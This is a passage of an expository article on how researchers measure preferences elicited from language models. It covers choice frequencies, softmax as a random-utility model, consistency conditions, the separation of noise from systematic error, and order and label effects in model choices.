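# Stability of preference inconsistencies elicited from AI systems

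## What is an elicited preference, and when is it inconsistent?

If a prompt describes two tasks and asks a language model to choose one, the model usually will, and a researcher can repeat the request many times and count the answers. An elicited preference is a preference inferred from such answers under a stated procedure. The term refers to a pattern in choices and implies nothing about feeling or consciousness. These patterns often contradict one another. A model may pick the first task under one wording and the second under another, or switch its pick when a third task that it hardly ever chooses is added. Economists and psychologists have studied the same contradictions in people for more than half a century, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

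Several groups now rely on such measurements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports task choices in some of its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, list AI welfare among the questions such choices may inform. Safety evaluators want to know which value a model favours when two conflict, because, as Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap*, the risk from a model depends on its propensities as well as its abilities. Other developers build agents that choose for people. Such an agent may turn a traveller's description of their tastes into dollar values for particular flights, a practice that Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) examined in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. People are not good at supervising such agents. *Should I State or Should I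 Show?* (2026) describes an experiment with two agents, one working from a person's written instructions and the other from that person's past choices. Participants delegated their decisions to the better agent about as often as they would have by chance.

### From a prompt to a choice frequency

Take a model that has to choose between proofreading a letter (A) and writing a limerick (B). The prompt describes both tasks and ends with an instruction to reply with A or B only. The researcher sends it, records the letter that comes back, and sends exactly the same prompt again. After 100 calls the tally stands at 60 for proofreading and 40 for the limerick. That tally is the choice frequency, and the elicited preference is for proofreading, by 60 to 40. (The example is invented, and so are all its numbers.)

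A model's internal parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, and its answer depends on the text it receives, so earlier calls don't affect later ones if the researcher keeps them separate. A person asked the same question a hundred times would remember earlier answers and probably repeat them. Calls to a model stop being independent in one long conversation, or in a product that saves notes about its user, because earlier answers become part of the next prompt. To avoid this, Buchanan and Foster (2026) ran every query in an isolated session when they put investment choices to twelve models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*.

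Wang and colleagues ran a real version of the letter and limerick example. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks or questions and randomised which one came first. Each model had to name its choice on the first line and then do the chosen work. For the longest tasks, the researchers cut the output off after 300 tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's input and output), but the model had no information about this limit when it chose.

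These authors call a preference revealed if the model has to do the work, and stated if it only says what it would choose and nothing depends on the answer. Mahajan and colleagues draw the distinction differently. They call a preference stated when a model compares two values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, and revealed when it picks an action in a detailed dilemma, although neither answer has consequences. Wang and colleagues object to an earlier study of that type because its "revealed" cases were hypothetical too. A reported gap between stated and revealed preference may therefore be a difference between what a model says and what it does, or only a difference between its answers to a short question and a long one.

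A model that must answer with one of two letters also cannot express indifference. When Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", individual models gave one of those answers in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. A forced choice would have turned all of these answers into apparent preferences.

### The sampling rule as a model of choice

The letter that comes back is a random draw. At each step a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

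P(A) = exp(u_A / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

Here u_A is the score of the token "A", the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the draw may stray from the highest score. Dividing P(A) by P(B) makes the sum cancel:

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B) / τ)

If a model picks option A over option B 60% of the time at temperature 1, the odds are 1.5 and A's score is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With the same scores, the model would pick A 69% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 98% of the time at temperature 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. A choice frequency is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature, and 100 picks out of 100 at temperature zero show which option scored higher but not by how much.

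Economists derived the same formula from a random utility model, in which each option has a value, a random term is added at each choice, and the option with the highest total is chosen. If the random terms are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take exactly the softmax form, and the model is called a logit model. Buchanan and Foster show that this model exactly describes a one-token answer, with the logits as the values and the temperature setting the size of the random term. Researchers have to infer the value a person places on each option from that person's choices, but they can read the logits of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, from a single run. For most of the closed models, Buchanan and Foster had to sample answers repeatedly instead.

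The match guarantees a good deal of consistency, but only within one prompt. Each option has a single score in that prompt, so the preferences cannot form a circle, and the odds of A against B depend on no other score. Suppose the prompt lists a third task, C. If the researcher blocks the model from answering "C", the odds between A and B stay the same. If the researcher instead deletes task C from the text, those odds can change, because the model computes u_A and u_B from the whole prompt. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) point out in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* that a multiple-choice prompt lists all its options together, so each option's score can depend on the others. Only experiments can show whether a task keeps its score from one prompt to the next.

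The simple logit formula also may not describe choice frequencies for models that write out some reasoning before they answer, as many current models do. That reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model draws its final letter, so the choice frequency is an average over many different texts. Buchanan and Foster used only models that answer directly.

### What consistency would require

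Choice theorists have listed the conditions that a chooser with one settled set of values would meet. Testing a language model against any of these conditions requires comparing its answers to different prompts, and softmax does not guarantee that those answers are consistent with each other.

A model's choice should not change when the same options are described differently. If it picks proofreading in 60 calls out of 100 when told that nine letters in ten come out clean, but in 45 when told that one in ten still contains errors, the difference is a framing effect. The standard human example comes from a survey about lung cancer treatment, which Tversky and Kahneman recount in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). One group read how many patients out of 100 survive surgery or radiation, and another group read how many die. The figures were equivalent, yet 18% favoured radiation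 in the survival version and 44% in the mortality version. Listing the same tasks in another order is also a redescription, and a change in choice that follows from position alone is an order effect.

Equivalent methods of asking should also reveal the same preference. This requirement is called procedure invariance. It fails if the model picks proofreading over the limerick in most calls but gives the limerick the higher score when asked to rate each task out of ten. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), compare the assumption to weighing objects, whose order by weight should not depend on how they are measured. Ford and colleagues apply it to money. If a model puts a traveller's maximum price at $300 for one flight and $340 for another, then at equal fares, adding a $40 surcharge to the second flight should make the traveller indifferent between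 them. The researchers ask the model for that surcharge directly and compare its answer with the difference between the two maximum prices.

Under transitivity, a model that prefers proofreading to the limerick, and the limerick to sorting a list of names, should also prefer proofreading to sorting. If it picks sorting over proofreading, its preferences form a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) pairs this condition with completeness, which requires that for any two options, the model either prefers one or ranks them equally. Together the two conditions yield a ranking. The usual argument against cycles is the money pump, in which a trader charges a fee for each swap around the cycle and hands back the original option at the end. Buchanan and Foster note that when a model trades on someone's behalf, that person pays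 the fees. When preferences are measured by choice frequencies, "prefers" has to mean "picks in more than half of the calls".

The remaining two conditions concern a longer menu. Put all three tasks into a single prompt, and suppose that sorting attracts few choices.

| Result in 100 calls | Proofread | Limerick | Sort | Odds, proofread to limerick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks only | 60 | 40 | – | 1.5 |
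| Sorting added, odds unchanged | 54 | 36 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Sorting added, odds changed | 50 | 40 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Sorting added, one share rises | 68 | 27 | 5 | 2.5 |

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the odds of proofreading against the limerick to stay at 1.5, and only the second row meets it. Regularity is a weaker demand: adding an option must never raise the share of an option already there. The third row satisfies it, while the fourth does not, because proofreading climbs from 60 to 68 when a task that almost nobody would want appears beside it. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, spell out the relation between the two. If all the odds stay constant, a newcomer takes its share from the others in proportion and no share can rise, so every breach of regularity is also a breach of IIA. The reverse does not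 hold. (Some authors use the name IIA for something else. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, treat it as equivalent to a strong form of transitivity, and in their scheme neither IIA nor regularity implies the other.)

A breach of IIA is not always a fault. If the sorting task were replaced with a second limerick task that differed from the first only in its wording, constant odds would produce a split of about 43 to 29 to 29, and proofreading would lose 17 points to a duplicate. It seems more sensible for the two limericks to share the original 40, although that breaches IIA by doubling the odds of proofreading against the first limerick. Transport researchers call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after an example in which a commuter is offered a second bus of another colour. Rajput and colleagues trace it to a counterexample by Debreu.

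Violations of regularity are harder to explain away than violations of constant odds. If adding a task leaves the values and random terms of the existing tasks unchanged, proofreading cannot win more often out of three than out of two, because in every draw where it beats two rivals, it also beats the limerick alone. This holds for any random utility model, whatever the distribution of its random terms, whereas constant odds depend on the logit form. A real violation of regularity therefore means that the added task changed the values or random terms of the others.

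The remaining conditions also differ in importance. Tversky and Kahneman observe that every theorist accepts invariance, which requires that redescribing the options not change the choice, but that transitivity is open to doubt when an option's value depends on what the chooser gave up for it, as it does with regret. On that view, a framing effect is stronger evidence against a settled preference than a cycle is, and much stronger evidence than a shift in the odds between two options when a third is added that resembles one of them.

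### Noise and systematic error

Any of these failures can occur by chance. With 100 calls per prompt, a true share of 50% will often be measured as 45% or 55%, so a cycle that depends on one 55–45 result may disappear on a second run. This variation between repeated answers to the same question is called response noise. Sampling produces most of it at ordinary temperatures, but not necessarily all. Rajput and colleagues tested a commercial service that returns a probability for each option instead of a sampled answer, and two identical calls still typically returned different probabilities.

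Ford and colleagues split each numerical answer into three parts:

answer = value implied by the best-fitting consistent preferences + persistent discrepancy + random error

Averaging over repeated calls reduces the random error, whose typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of calls, but it does not reduce the persistent discrepancy. A persistent discrepancy in a predictable direction is a systematic inconsistency.

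Suppose being listed first raises either task's chance of being chosen by ten percentage points, and the prompt always lists proofreading first. After 100 calls, the researcher estimates that proofreading is chosen 70% of the time, give or take 9 points. After 10,000 calls, the estimate is still 70%, give or take 0.9. Another researcher who lists the limerick first and makes the same number of calls will get 50%, just as precisely. More calls shrink the margin of error but don't correct either estimate, because both combine the preference for a task with the effect of its position.

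An inconsistency can remain after averaging over repeated answers. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) tests beliefs instead of preferences, by checking whether the probabilities that a model assigns to a statement and to its opposite sum to one. For a Llama model, the average discrepancy was 0.184 between single answers and 0.168 after averaging over repeats, a reduction of less than a tenth. When the highest-scoring token was always chosen, which amounts to temperature zero, the discrepancy was 0.200. A Qwen model returned the same answer in all 80 repeats of each request, so averaging left its discrepancy unchanged.

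Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a systematic effect as noise. They often randomise the order of the options and pool the results, which is sensible but can hide an effect of order. A model that always picks the first option will then show a 50–50 split, just like a model with no leaning. Researchers can easily tell the two apart if they recorded the order in each call, but they can't do so without that record.

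Even a well-measured discrepancy does not show which answer to trust. If the prices a model assigns to two flights persistently disagree with the surcharge it gives for swapping them, no single set of dollar values fits both. Assuming the traveller's own preferences fit such a set, at least one method must give wrong values for them. Ford and colleagues note that their test measures agreement among the model's answers. An agent could therefore pass it and still buy the wrong ticket.

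## How can a systematic inconsistency be told apart from noise?

Suppose a model again puts a traveller's maximum prices for two flights at $300 and $340. These prices imply that a $40 surcharge would make the traveller indifferent between the flights, but when the researcher asks for that surcharge directly, the model answers $10. Each figure is an average over 15 calls. The $30 gap may be a real contradiction, or the answers may vary so much that averages over 15 calls are often off by that amount. To decide, the researcher needs to know how large a gap noise alone would produce.

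### Fitting one set of values

To separate persistent discrepancies from random error, Ford and colleagues first find the best fit, which is the set of dollar values, one per item, that minimises the sum of squared differences between the average answers and the answers those values imply. For the two flights, the best-fit values are $310 and $330, which imply a surcharge of $20. Each of the three average answers differs from the fit by $10. The researchers summarise these differences by their root mean square, T, which is also $10 here.

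Noise inflates T. If every question gets n calls and single answers vary around their mean with variance σ², then on average

T² = ((Q − r) / Q) × σ²/n + mean of δ²

Here Q is the number of questions, r is the number of independent values the fit can adjust, and δ is the persistent discrepancy of each question. The fraction in front is less than one because the fitted values adjust to the noisy averages and absorb some of the noise. With three questions, two adjustable values and a standard deviation of $30 between single answers, noise alone would give a T of about $4.50 after 15 calls per question and about 45 cents after 1,500. A persistent discrepancy of $10 would not shrink with more calls.

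The formula gives an average, but the researcher also needs to know how often noise would produce a T as high as the observed value. To estimate this, Ford and colleagues build artificial data in which the preferences are consistent. For each question, they compute how far each real answer deviates from the mean. They then draw from those deviations at random, add each draw to the fitted value, refit the dollar values and compute T again. They repeat this 2,000 times, and the p-value is the share of rounds with a T at least as large as the real one. With bell-shaped noise, the $30 gap would occur by chance about once in 40 rounds. That is too often to meet the threshold Ford and colleagues set. They tested nine groups of questions per model and required a p-value below 0.0056 in each to allow for the number of tests.

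T does not show which answers are wrong. The fit assigned a $10 error to each of the three answers, although the surcharge alone might have been off by $30. Ford and colleagues also used only one wording for each type of question, so a discrepancy that persists over repeats might still shrink or grow if they rephrased the question.

### Subtracting noise from a shift

Often the comparison involves only two prompts. To test whether an added option changes the odds between two others, Rajput and colleagues compared a prompt listing A and B with one listing A, B and C. They measured the log-odds, ln(P(A)/P(B)), whose unit is the nat. (A shift of 0.3 nats turns a 60% share into about 67%.)

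Let s be the true shift, and let e₂ and e₃ be the random errors in the log-odds from the two-option and three-option prompts. The observed shift is d = s + e₃ − e₂. If the errors are independent and average zero, the cross terms vanish when d is squared and averaged:

E[d²] = s² + Var(e₃) + Var(e₂)

The squared shift is therefore too large, on average, by the noise in both measurements. To estimate that noise, the researchers ran each prompt twice. The difference between two runs of the same prompt contains no shift, only two errors, so the squared repeat differences n₃² and n₂² average 2Var(e₃) and 2Var(e₂). Half their sum is, on average, exactly the amount to remove:

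y = d² − (n₃² + n₂²) / 2

This is the squared excess, and its average is s² no matter how noisy either prompt is. A single value of y means little and can be negative. Rajput and colleagues averaged it over many test items, then took the square root.

The mean squared repeat difference is subtracted from the mean squared shift because independent errors add up in squares. Subtracting average sizes instead can underestimate the shift. Suppose the true shift is 0.3 nats and each error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The observed shifts then average about 0.30 in size and the repeat differences about 0.11, so subtracting these averages gives only 0.19. Subtracting the mean squares gives 0.11 − 0.02 = 0.09, whose square root is the true shift of 0.3.

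Absolute differences can also show an effect when there is no true shift. Suppose the true shift is zero but the longer prompt is noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.3 against 0.1. The average absolute shift between the prompts is then 0.25. Absolute differences between repeats of the same prompt average 0.23 across the two prompts, and subtracting this leaves a spurious effect of about 0.03. Subtracting the average for the shorter prompt alone would leave 0.14. Rajput and colleagues saw this upward bias in simulated data with no true shift, while the excess calculated from squared differences averaged zero.

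Squaring discards the direction, however. If an added option moves half the items up by 0.3 and the other half down by 0.3, every shift will recur on a second run, but nobody could predict the direction for a new item. A researcher who wants to show a predictable direction also needs the signed average. When Rajput and colleagues added an option from an unrelated topic, the root-mean-square shift was at least 0.20 nats in their main datasets, but the signed average was only about 0.05.

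### True preferences and errors

Experiments on people usually yield single choices instead of probabilities, and psychologists have developed a different model for such choices. Birnbaum traces it to a 1971 paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic, who wanted a clear null hypothesis for preference reversals between two ways of evaluating lotteries. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) sets out the modern version in full. In this version, each person truly prefers one option throughout a short session but sometimes gives the other answer by mistake. The experimenter asks the same question twice, with other questions in between, and treats every change of answer as an error.

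If a person has an error rate of 10% and is asked the same question twice, they answer correctly and then wrongly with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and wrongly and then correctly with the same probability. The two answers therefore differ 18% of the time. In general, the reversal rate is 2e(1 − e), where e is the error rate, so an experimenter can work out e by counting reversals.

Birnbaum illustrates this with a choice between two gambles, one of which pays at least as much as the other in every case and sometimes more. Suppose 100 people make the choice twice, and 25 pick the worse gamble the first time and 25 the second time. They may have misread the question, or they may follow a rule such as always taking the safer gamble. If 65 people choose the better gamble twice, 15 choose the worse one twice and 20 switch, the estimated error rate is 11.3%, and about 18% of people truly prefer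 the worse gamble. In a different sample, where 64 people choose the better gamble twice, 4 choose the worse one twice and 32 switch, the data would fit a population in which everybody prefers the better gamble and errs 20% of the time.

Birnbaum notes that a "true" preference need not be correct and may change with the instructions, or once somebody points out the mistake. The 18% estimate assumes that people make errors at the same rate whichever gamble they truly prefer. Without that assumption, the first set of data fits perfectly with anything from about 65% to 85% of people truly preferring the better gamble, though it still rules out 100%.

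### Why lopsided switching is not enough

In a framing experiment, the same people may choose between the same options under two descriptions. If they make errors equally often under both, noise alone should cause about as many people to switch from A to B as from B to A, so an imbalance suggests a framing effect. But if they make more errors under one description, noise can produce an imbalance even when nobody's true preference changes.

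| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| People who truly prefer A | 80% | 80% |
| Error rate | 5% | 25% |
| Observed choices of A | 77% | 65% |
| Reversals when the same description is repeated | 9.5% | 37.5% |

About 20 people in 100 choose A under the first description and B under the second, while about 8 do the opposite. A standard significance test would almost certainly detect this imbalance in a large enough sample. The repeats show that it comes from a difference in error rates, because correcting each observed share for its own error rate gives 80% under both descriptions.

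A change in the majority preference between descriptions is better evidence of a systematic inconsistency, because errors pull the observed share towards 50% but never past it, as long as each description has one error rate below 50%. This does not hold if the error rate depends on the preference. For example, if 80% of people truly prefer A but 40% of their answers are errors, and those who prefer B never err, only 48% of answers will favour A.

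Sometimes people's true preferences do change from one problem to another. *Bayesian methods for analyzing true-and-error models* (Lee, 2018) reanalysed the choices of 107 people who answered two gambling problems twice each. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, requires a person to prefer the risky option in both problems or the safe option in both. The most common pattern, shown by 43 people, was to choose the risky option in the first problem and the safe one in the second, on both occasions. Lee compared three models that ruled out a true change of preference between the problems with three that allowed it. The first three fitted the data badly, even the one with four separate error rates, and practically all the statistical support went to the models that allowed a change.

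For a language model, the drop from 77% to 65% would persist over any number of calls, so it would not be response noise. But the second wording might only make the model's answers more random, without favouring B.

### What independent calls cannot show

The true-and-error model works because a person keeps the same preference when a question is repeated. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that true preferences stay fixed within a block of trials and may change between blocks. Independent calls to a language model have no such blocks, since each call starts without the context of earlier calls.

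The model that picks proofreading over the limerick in 60% of calls may have two fixed preferences, one for each task, and draw the preference for proofreading in 60% of calls. Or it may have a single preference for proofreading and err in 40% of calls. In both cases, two successive calls disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A million more calls would measure the 60% very precisely but would not show which explanation is right. With people, the two explanations are easy to distinguish by asking each person twice. Among 100 people with fixed preferences and no errors, nobody would switch, whereas 100 people who all preferred proofreading and erred 40% of the time would produce about 48 switches.

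Psychologists disagree about which account fits people. Birnbaum contrasts the fixed-preference account with the approach of Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in which a person draws at random from a mixture of preference orders for each choice. When a researcher queries a model in separate sessions, the draws are independent by design, so the only evidence about a pair of options is how often the model chooses each one.

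Evidence for a mixture then has to come from patterns across several pairs. For example, with the sorting task added, the model's calls might divide equally among three rankings: proofreading–limerick–sorting, limerick–sorting–proofreading and sorting–proofreading–limerick. Each ranking is transitive, but the pooled answers favour proofreading over the limerick, the limerick over sorting, and sorting over proofreading, each by two to one. A single ranking with independent noise of the same kind on every task cannot produce this cycle.

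Mixtures of rankings have limits as well. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested for them with conditions that include this one, for any three options:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The cycle of two-to-one preferences exactly meets the limit of 1, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If each preference in the cycle rose to 70%, the sum would be 1.1, and no mixture of rankings could account for the answers.

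Testing several pairs can also help explain why two wordings give different results. A wording that only adds randomness should move every pair towards 50–50, whereas one that favours a particular kind of task should move pairs further from 50–50 if the model already preferred that kind.

Even patterns across pairs do not fully separate systematic inconsistency from noise. Chawla and colleagues argue that models draw on several rankings, but acknowledge that random terms correlated across comparisons could produce the same data.

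Putting several choices in one conversation can show whether a model's answers are correlated, which separate calls cannot. Suppose a model ranks proofreading first, a limerick second and sorting third in 60% of conversations, and reverses the order in the other 40%. It would then choose proofreading over the limerick and the limerick over sorting in the same 60% of conversations. If the errors in the two answers were independent, it would make both choices in only 36% of conversations. However, the first answer may influence the second. One check would be to replace the first answer with its opposite. If the second answer changes to match the replacement, the correlation comes at least partly from the text of the conversation.

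### Repeats, paraphrases, items and models

Researchers may call a result stable after varying quite different things.

| Stable across | What the researcher changes | What instability would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | Nothing | Response noise |
| Paraphrases | The wording, with the same options | An effect that depends on the phrasing |
| Items | The tasks or scenarios | An effect that depends on particular content |
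| Models | The model | An effect that some models lack or reverse |

Stability at one of these levels does not guarantee stability at the next. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models answered multiple-choice questions in their original form and in five paraphrases. Only a minority of the models consistently gave the same answer to all six versions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) makes a similar comparison and concludes that a single prompt per question gives an incomplete view of reliability. Both papers used benchmark questions with correct answers. Preferences could easily vary more, because they have no correct answer to keep them stable.

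Items matter because extra calls to the same few questions soon stop helping. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger pool and gives the variance of the average score as

(V + W/K) / n

V is the variance between questions in their expected scores, W is the average variance of single answers to the same question, K is the number of answers per question, and n is the number of questions. In Miller's example, the expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half, but more repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds. Under the same assumptions, asking 20 questions 100 times each is about as informative as asking 59 different questions once. A researcher who counts the 2,000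 answers as independent observations will report a margin of error nearly six times too small.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Žatuchin in which raising the number of repeats from 1 to 20 increased the generalisability coefficient, the share of variation in the scores that fresh measurements would reproduce, only from 0.347 to 0.365. Repeats also do little to reduce the effect of the measurement method. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, repeated every measurement five times and still found that a model's preferences depended heavily on the format of the question.

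A comparison between models can be stable even when their scores are not. Didenko and colleagues measured the cultural values of 20 models by having them choose between two defensible courses of action. The models kept broadly the same rank order when the role, topic, language or temperature changed, although their scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale. These results support the claim that one model leans further towards a value than another, but not that it chooses that value 70% of the time.

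Averaging over paraphrases and items does not replace checking them separately. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six sets of scenarios and two orders of presentation. When the researchers averaged over all 12 combinations, four of the models showed a clear ranking of moral principles. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual combinations.

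### Identical answers at temperature zero

Getting the same answer 100 times at temperature zero doesn't show that a preference is robust. A model that picks proofreading in 51% of calls at temperature 1 and a model that picks it in 99% will both pick it every time at temperature zero. The identical answers show that the choice is stable across repeats, but not whether it would hold across paraphrases, items or other models.

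Temperature zero can also distort the size of an effect. If a new description lowers the share of answers choosing proofreading from 55% to 45%, temperature zero turns this into a drop from 100% to 0%. A much larger drop, from 95% to 55%, disappears because both shares become 100%. For this reason, Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In a true-or-false test whose expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature zero rounds each score to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also bias the average. If the expected scores are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the mean rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

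Even temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often two models changed their verdicts on other models' answers in repeated trials. Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero reduced the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In another test, which Didenko and colleagues cite, a large open-weight model produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. The texts varied because of how the computer grouped requests for processing, and all 1,000 were identical when software removed this dependence.

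If a service reveals token probabilities and the model answers in one token, a researcher can avoid sampling noise by reading the probabilities of the possible answers directly. Wasson and colleagues did this for two possible answers, and the same prompt returned the same values each time. Reversing the order of the two scenarios still changed the ranking of moral principles, or the way the choices failed to form a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases.

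Rajput and colleagues compared a noisy hosted service with two systems that had no run-to-run noise. One scored each option separately, and adding an option moved its odds by 0.01 to 0.03 nats. The other received all the options in one prompt, and adding an option moved its odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, more than it moved the hosted service's odds.

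## Do order, labels and wording change what a model chooses?

Some models reverse their choice when only the order of the two options changes. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts also gave one of nine deadlines, ranging from one month to 50 years, and the rest gave none. Each model received 960 prompts, which covered every combination of deadline condition, reward, option order, label style and eight descriptions of the scenario.

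Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, chose between an option that pays out in six months and one that pays out in ten years. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the six-month option pays out in time, but the model took the ten-year option in 47% to 53% of these prompts. It mostly picked whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it kept its choice in 6%, 0% and 6% of prompt pairs at the three deadlines. Random 50–50 answers would have matched in about half the pairs, so response noise cannot explain figures this low. Without a deadline, or with one of ten years or more, the model kept its choice in at least 92% of pairs.

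A moderately low figure could reflect either order bias or noise. GPT-5.4 kept its choice in 73% of pairs at the 50-year deadline, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret as a drift towards order bias. But the model took the ten-year option in 82% of those prompts, and two independent answers with that probability would agree 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²), so noise alone could account for the reversals. The reversals would show an order effect only if they favoured one position.

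The order of the options clearly changes what two of Anthropic's models choose. Without a deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option in 100% of prompts that listed it second and 23% of those that listed it first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 94% and 17%. Both models favoured the second option, whereas the Qwen model favoured the first when it had a deadline of one to five years. Order made little difference to Claude Opus 4.7's choices (96% and 92%).

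The letters attached to the options could also matter. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* distinguishes position bias, a preference for a place in the list, from selection bias, a preference for a label such as "A". Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed only the labels, from a and b to x and y. Most models almost never changed their answer when the deadline was six months or ten years, which exactly matches one of the options, but several did so more often at deadlines of one to five years. Changing the letters made practically no difference for the small Qwen model. In an ordinary two-option prompt, "A" labels the first option, so a preference for "A" and a preference for the first option cause the same reversals, but printing B above A would separate them.

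### Order effects in shopping agents

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found order effects in shopping agents that labels cannot explain, because the agents chose by clicking. Each agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs of a simulated shop and had to put one product in the cart. The researchers tested 17 models on 50 pairs of similar products. They then selected new pairs with identical customer ratings, and finally edited their pages so that the prices matched too. The table shows the change in a product's chance of being chosen, in percentage points, when the agent viewed it first.

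| | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −53.6 | −42.7 |
| People | +4.0 | – | – |

In the original pairs, order had a statistically significant effect on only four of the 17 models, three of which favoured the first product. When ratings and prices were equal, it had a significant effect on 13, and 12 of those favoured the second product. The exception, GPT-4.1 Nano, chose the first product nearly every time. Order seems to matter mainly when little else distinguishes the products. The clearest example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose order effect grew from 10.5 to 47.4 points on the same pairs of products once their prices matched.

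The human baseline comes from 30 people who made 50 choices each among the original pairs. Their 4-point order effect was not significant. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents were more biased than people on every dimension they measured, but on the original pairs, four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Nano) had smaller estimated order effects than the human participants. The agents' large effects appeared mostly in the matched pairs, which the participants never saw. People might also rely on order when two products have the same rating and price.

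### What counterbalancing cancels

Researchers usually correct for order effects by counterbalancing, which means asking every question in both orders and averaging the results. In the earlier example, being listed first added ten percentage points to either task's share, so proofreading got 70% when listed first and 50% when listed second. The average, 60%, is the share it would have had without any position effect.

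The bonus cancels there because it is the same number of points in both orders. A strong habit can't work like that, since no share can exceed 100%. It is more plausible that position adds a constant to the log-odds, which have no ceiling. Let d be the log-odds of proofreading against the limerick without a position effect, and let b be the bonus for first place:

log-odds when proofreading is first = d + b

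log-odds when proofreading is second = d − b

The average of the two log-odds is d, however large b is, but this doesn't hold for the shares, whose average differs from the share that d implies. If d = 1, proofreading's share should be 73%, but the average shares are as follows.

| Bonus for first place (b) | Share when first | Share when second | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
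| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 2% | 51% |

As long as the bonus is the same in both orders, the average stays on the correct side of 50%, but it understates the preference. If the habit is strong enough, the researcher will record a clear preference as indifference. Averaging the log-odds instead would return 73% in every row, but it requires accurate estimates of extreme shares. In the last row, 100 calls with proofreading first would probably yield no limericks, which would give proofreading a 100% share and infinite log-odds.

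*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) ranked 32 qualities that a future update might improve in a model, such as honesty, self-understanding and pride. Four models chose between the qualities in all 496 possible pairs, with each pair shown once in each order. The choice changed with the order in 18.8% of pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra, 19.8% for Gemma4-31B, 43.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. Yazan scored these pairs as ties.

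A model that answered at random would reverse in half of all pairs, so these reversal rates alone can't distinguish position bias from noise. Yazan also reports an index of position bias, which is 0 if position makes no difference and 1 if the model always picks the same slot. The index was 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.07 for GPT-5.6-Terra. If it is the difference between the shares of choices each slot received, nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's reversals favoured the same slot, while about 30% of GPT-5.6-Terra's favoured the slot it chose less often.

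As Yazan points out, the ties pull a quality's score towards 50%. Claude Sonnet 5's ranking may therefore be flatter than its preferences, and differences between its scores and GPT-5.6-Terra's partly reflect how often each model chooses by position. In Qwen3.8-27B's ranking, honesty won exactly 50% of its match-ups, but the combined score doesn't show whether the model preferred honesty to half of the other qualities or often chose by position when honesty was an option.

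### Rewordings that keep the question the same

Reordering a list of options doesn't change the question. When the wording changes, the researcher has to judge whether a chooser with stable preferences could have a reason to answer differently.

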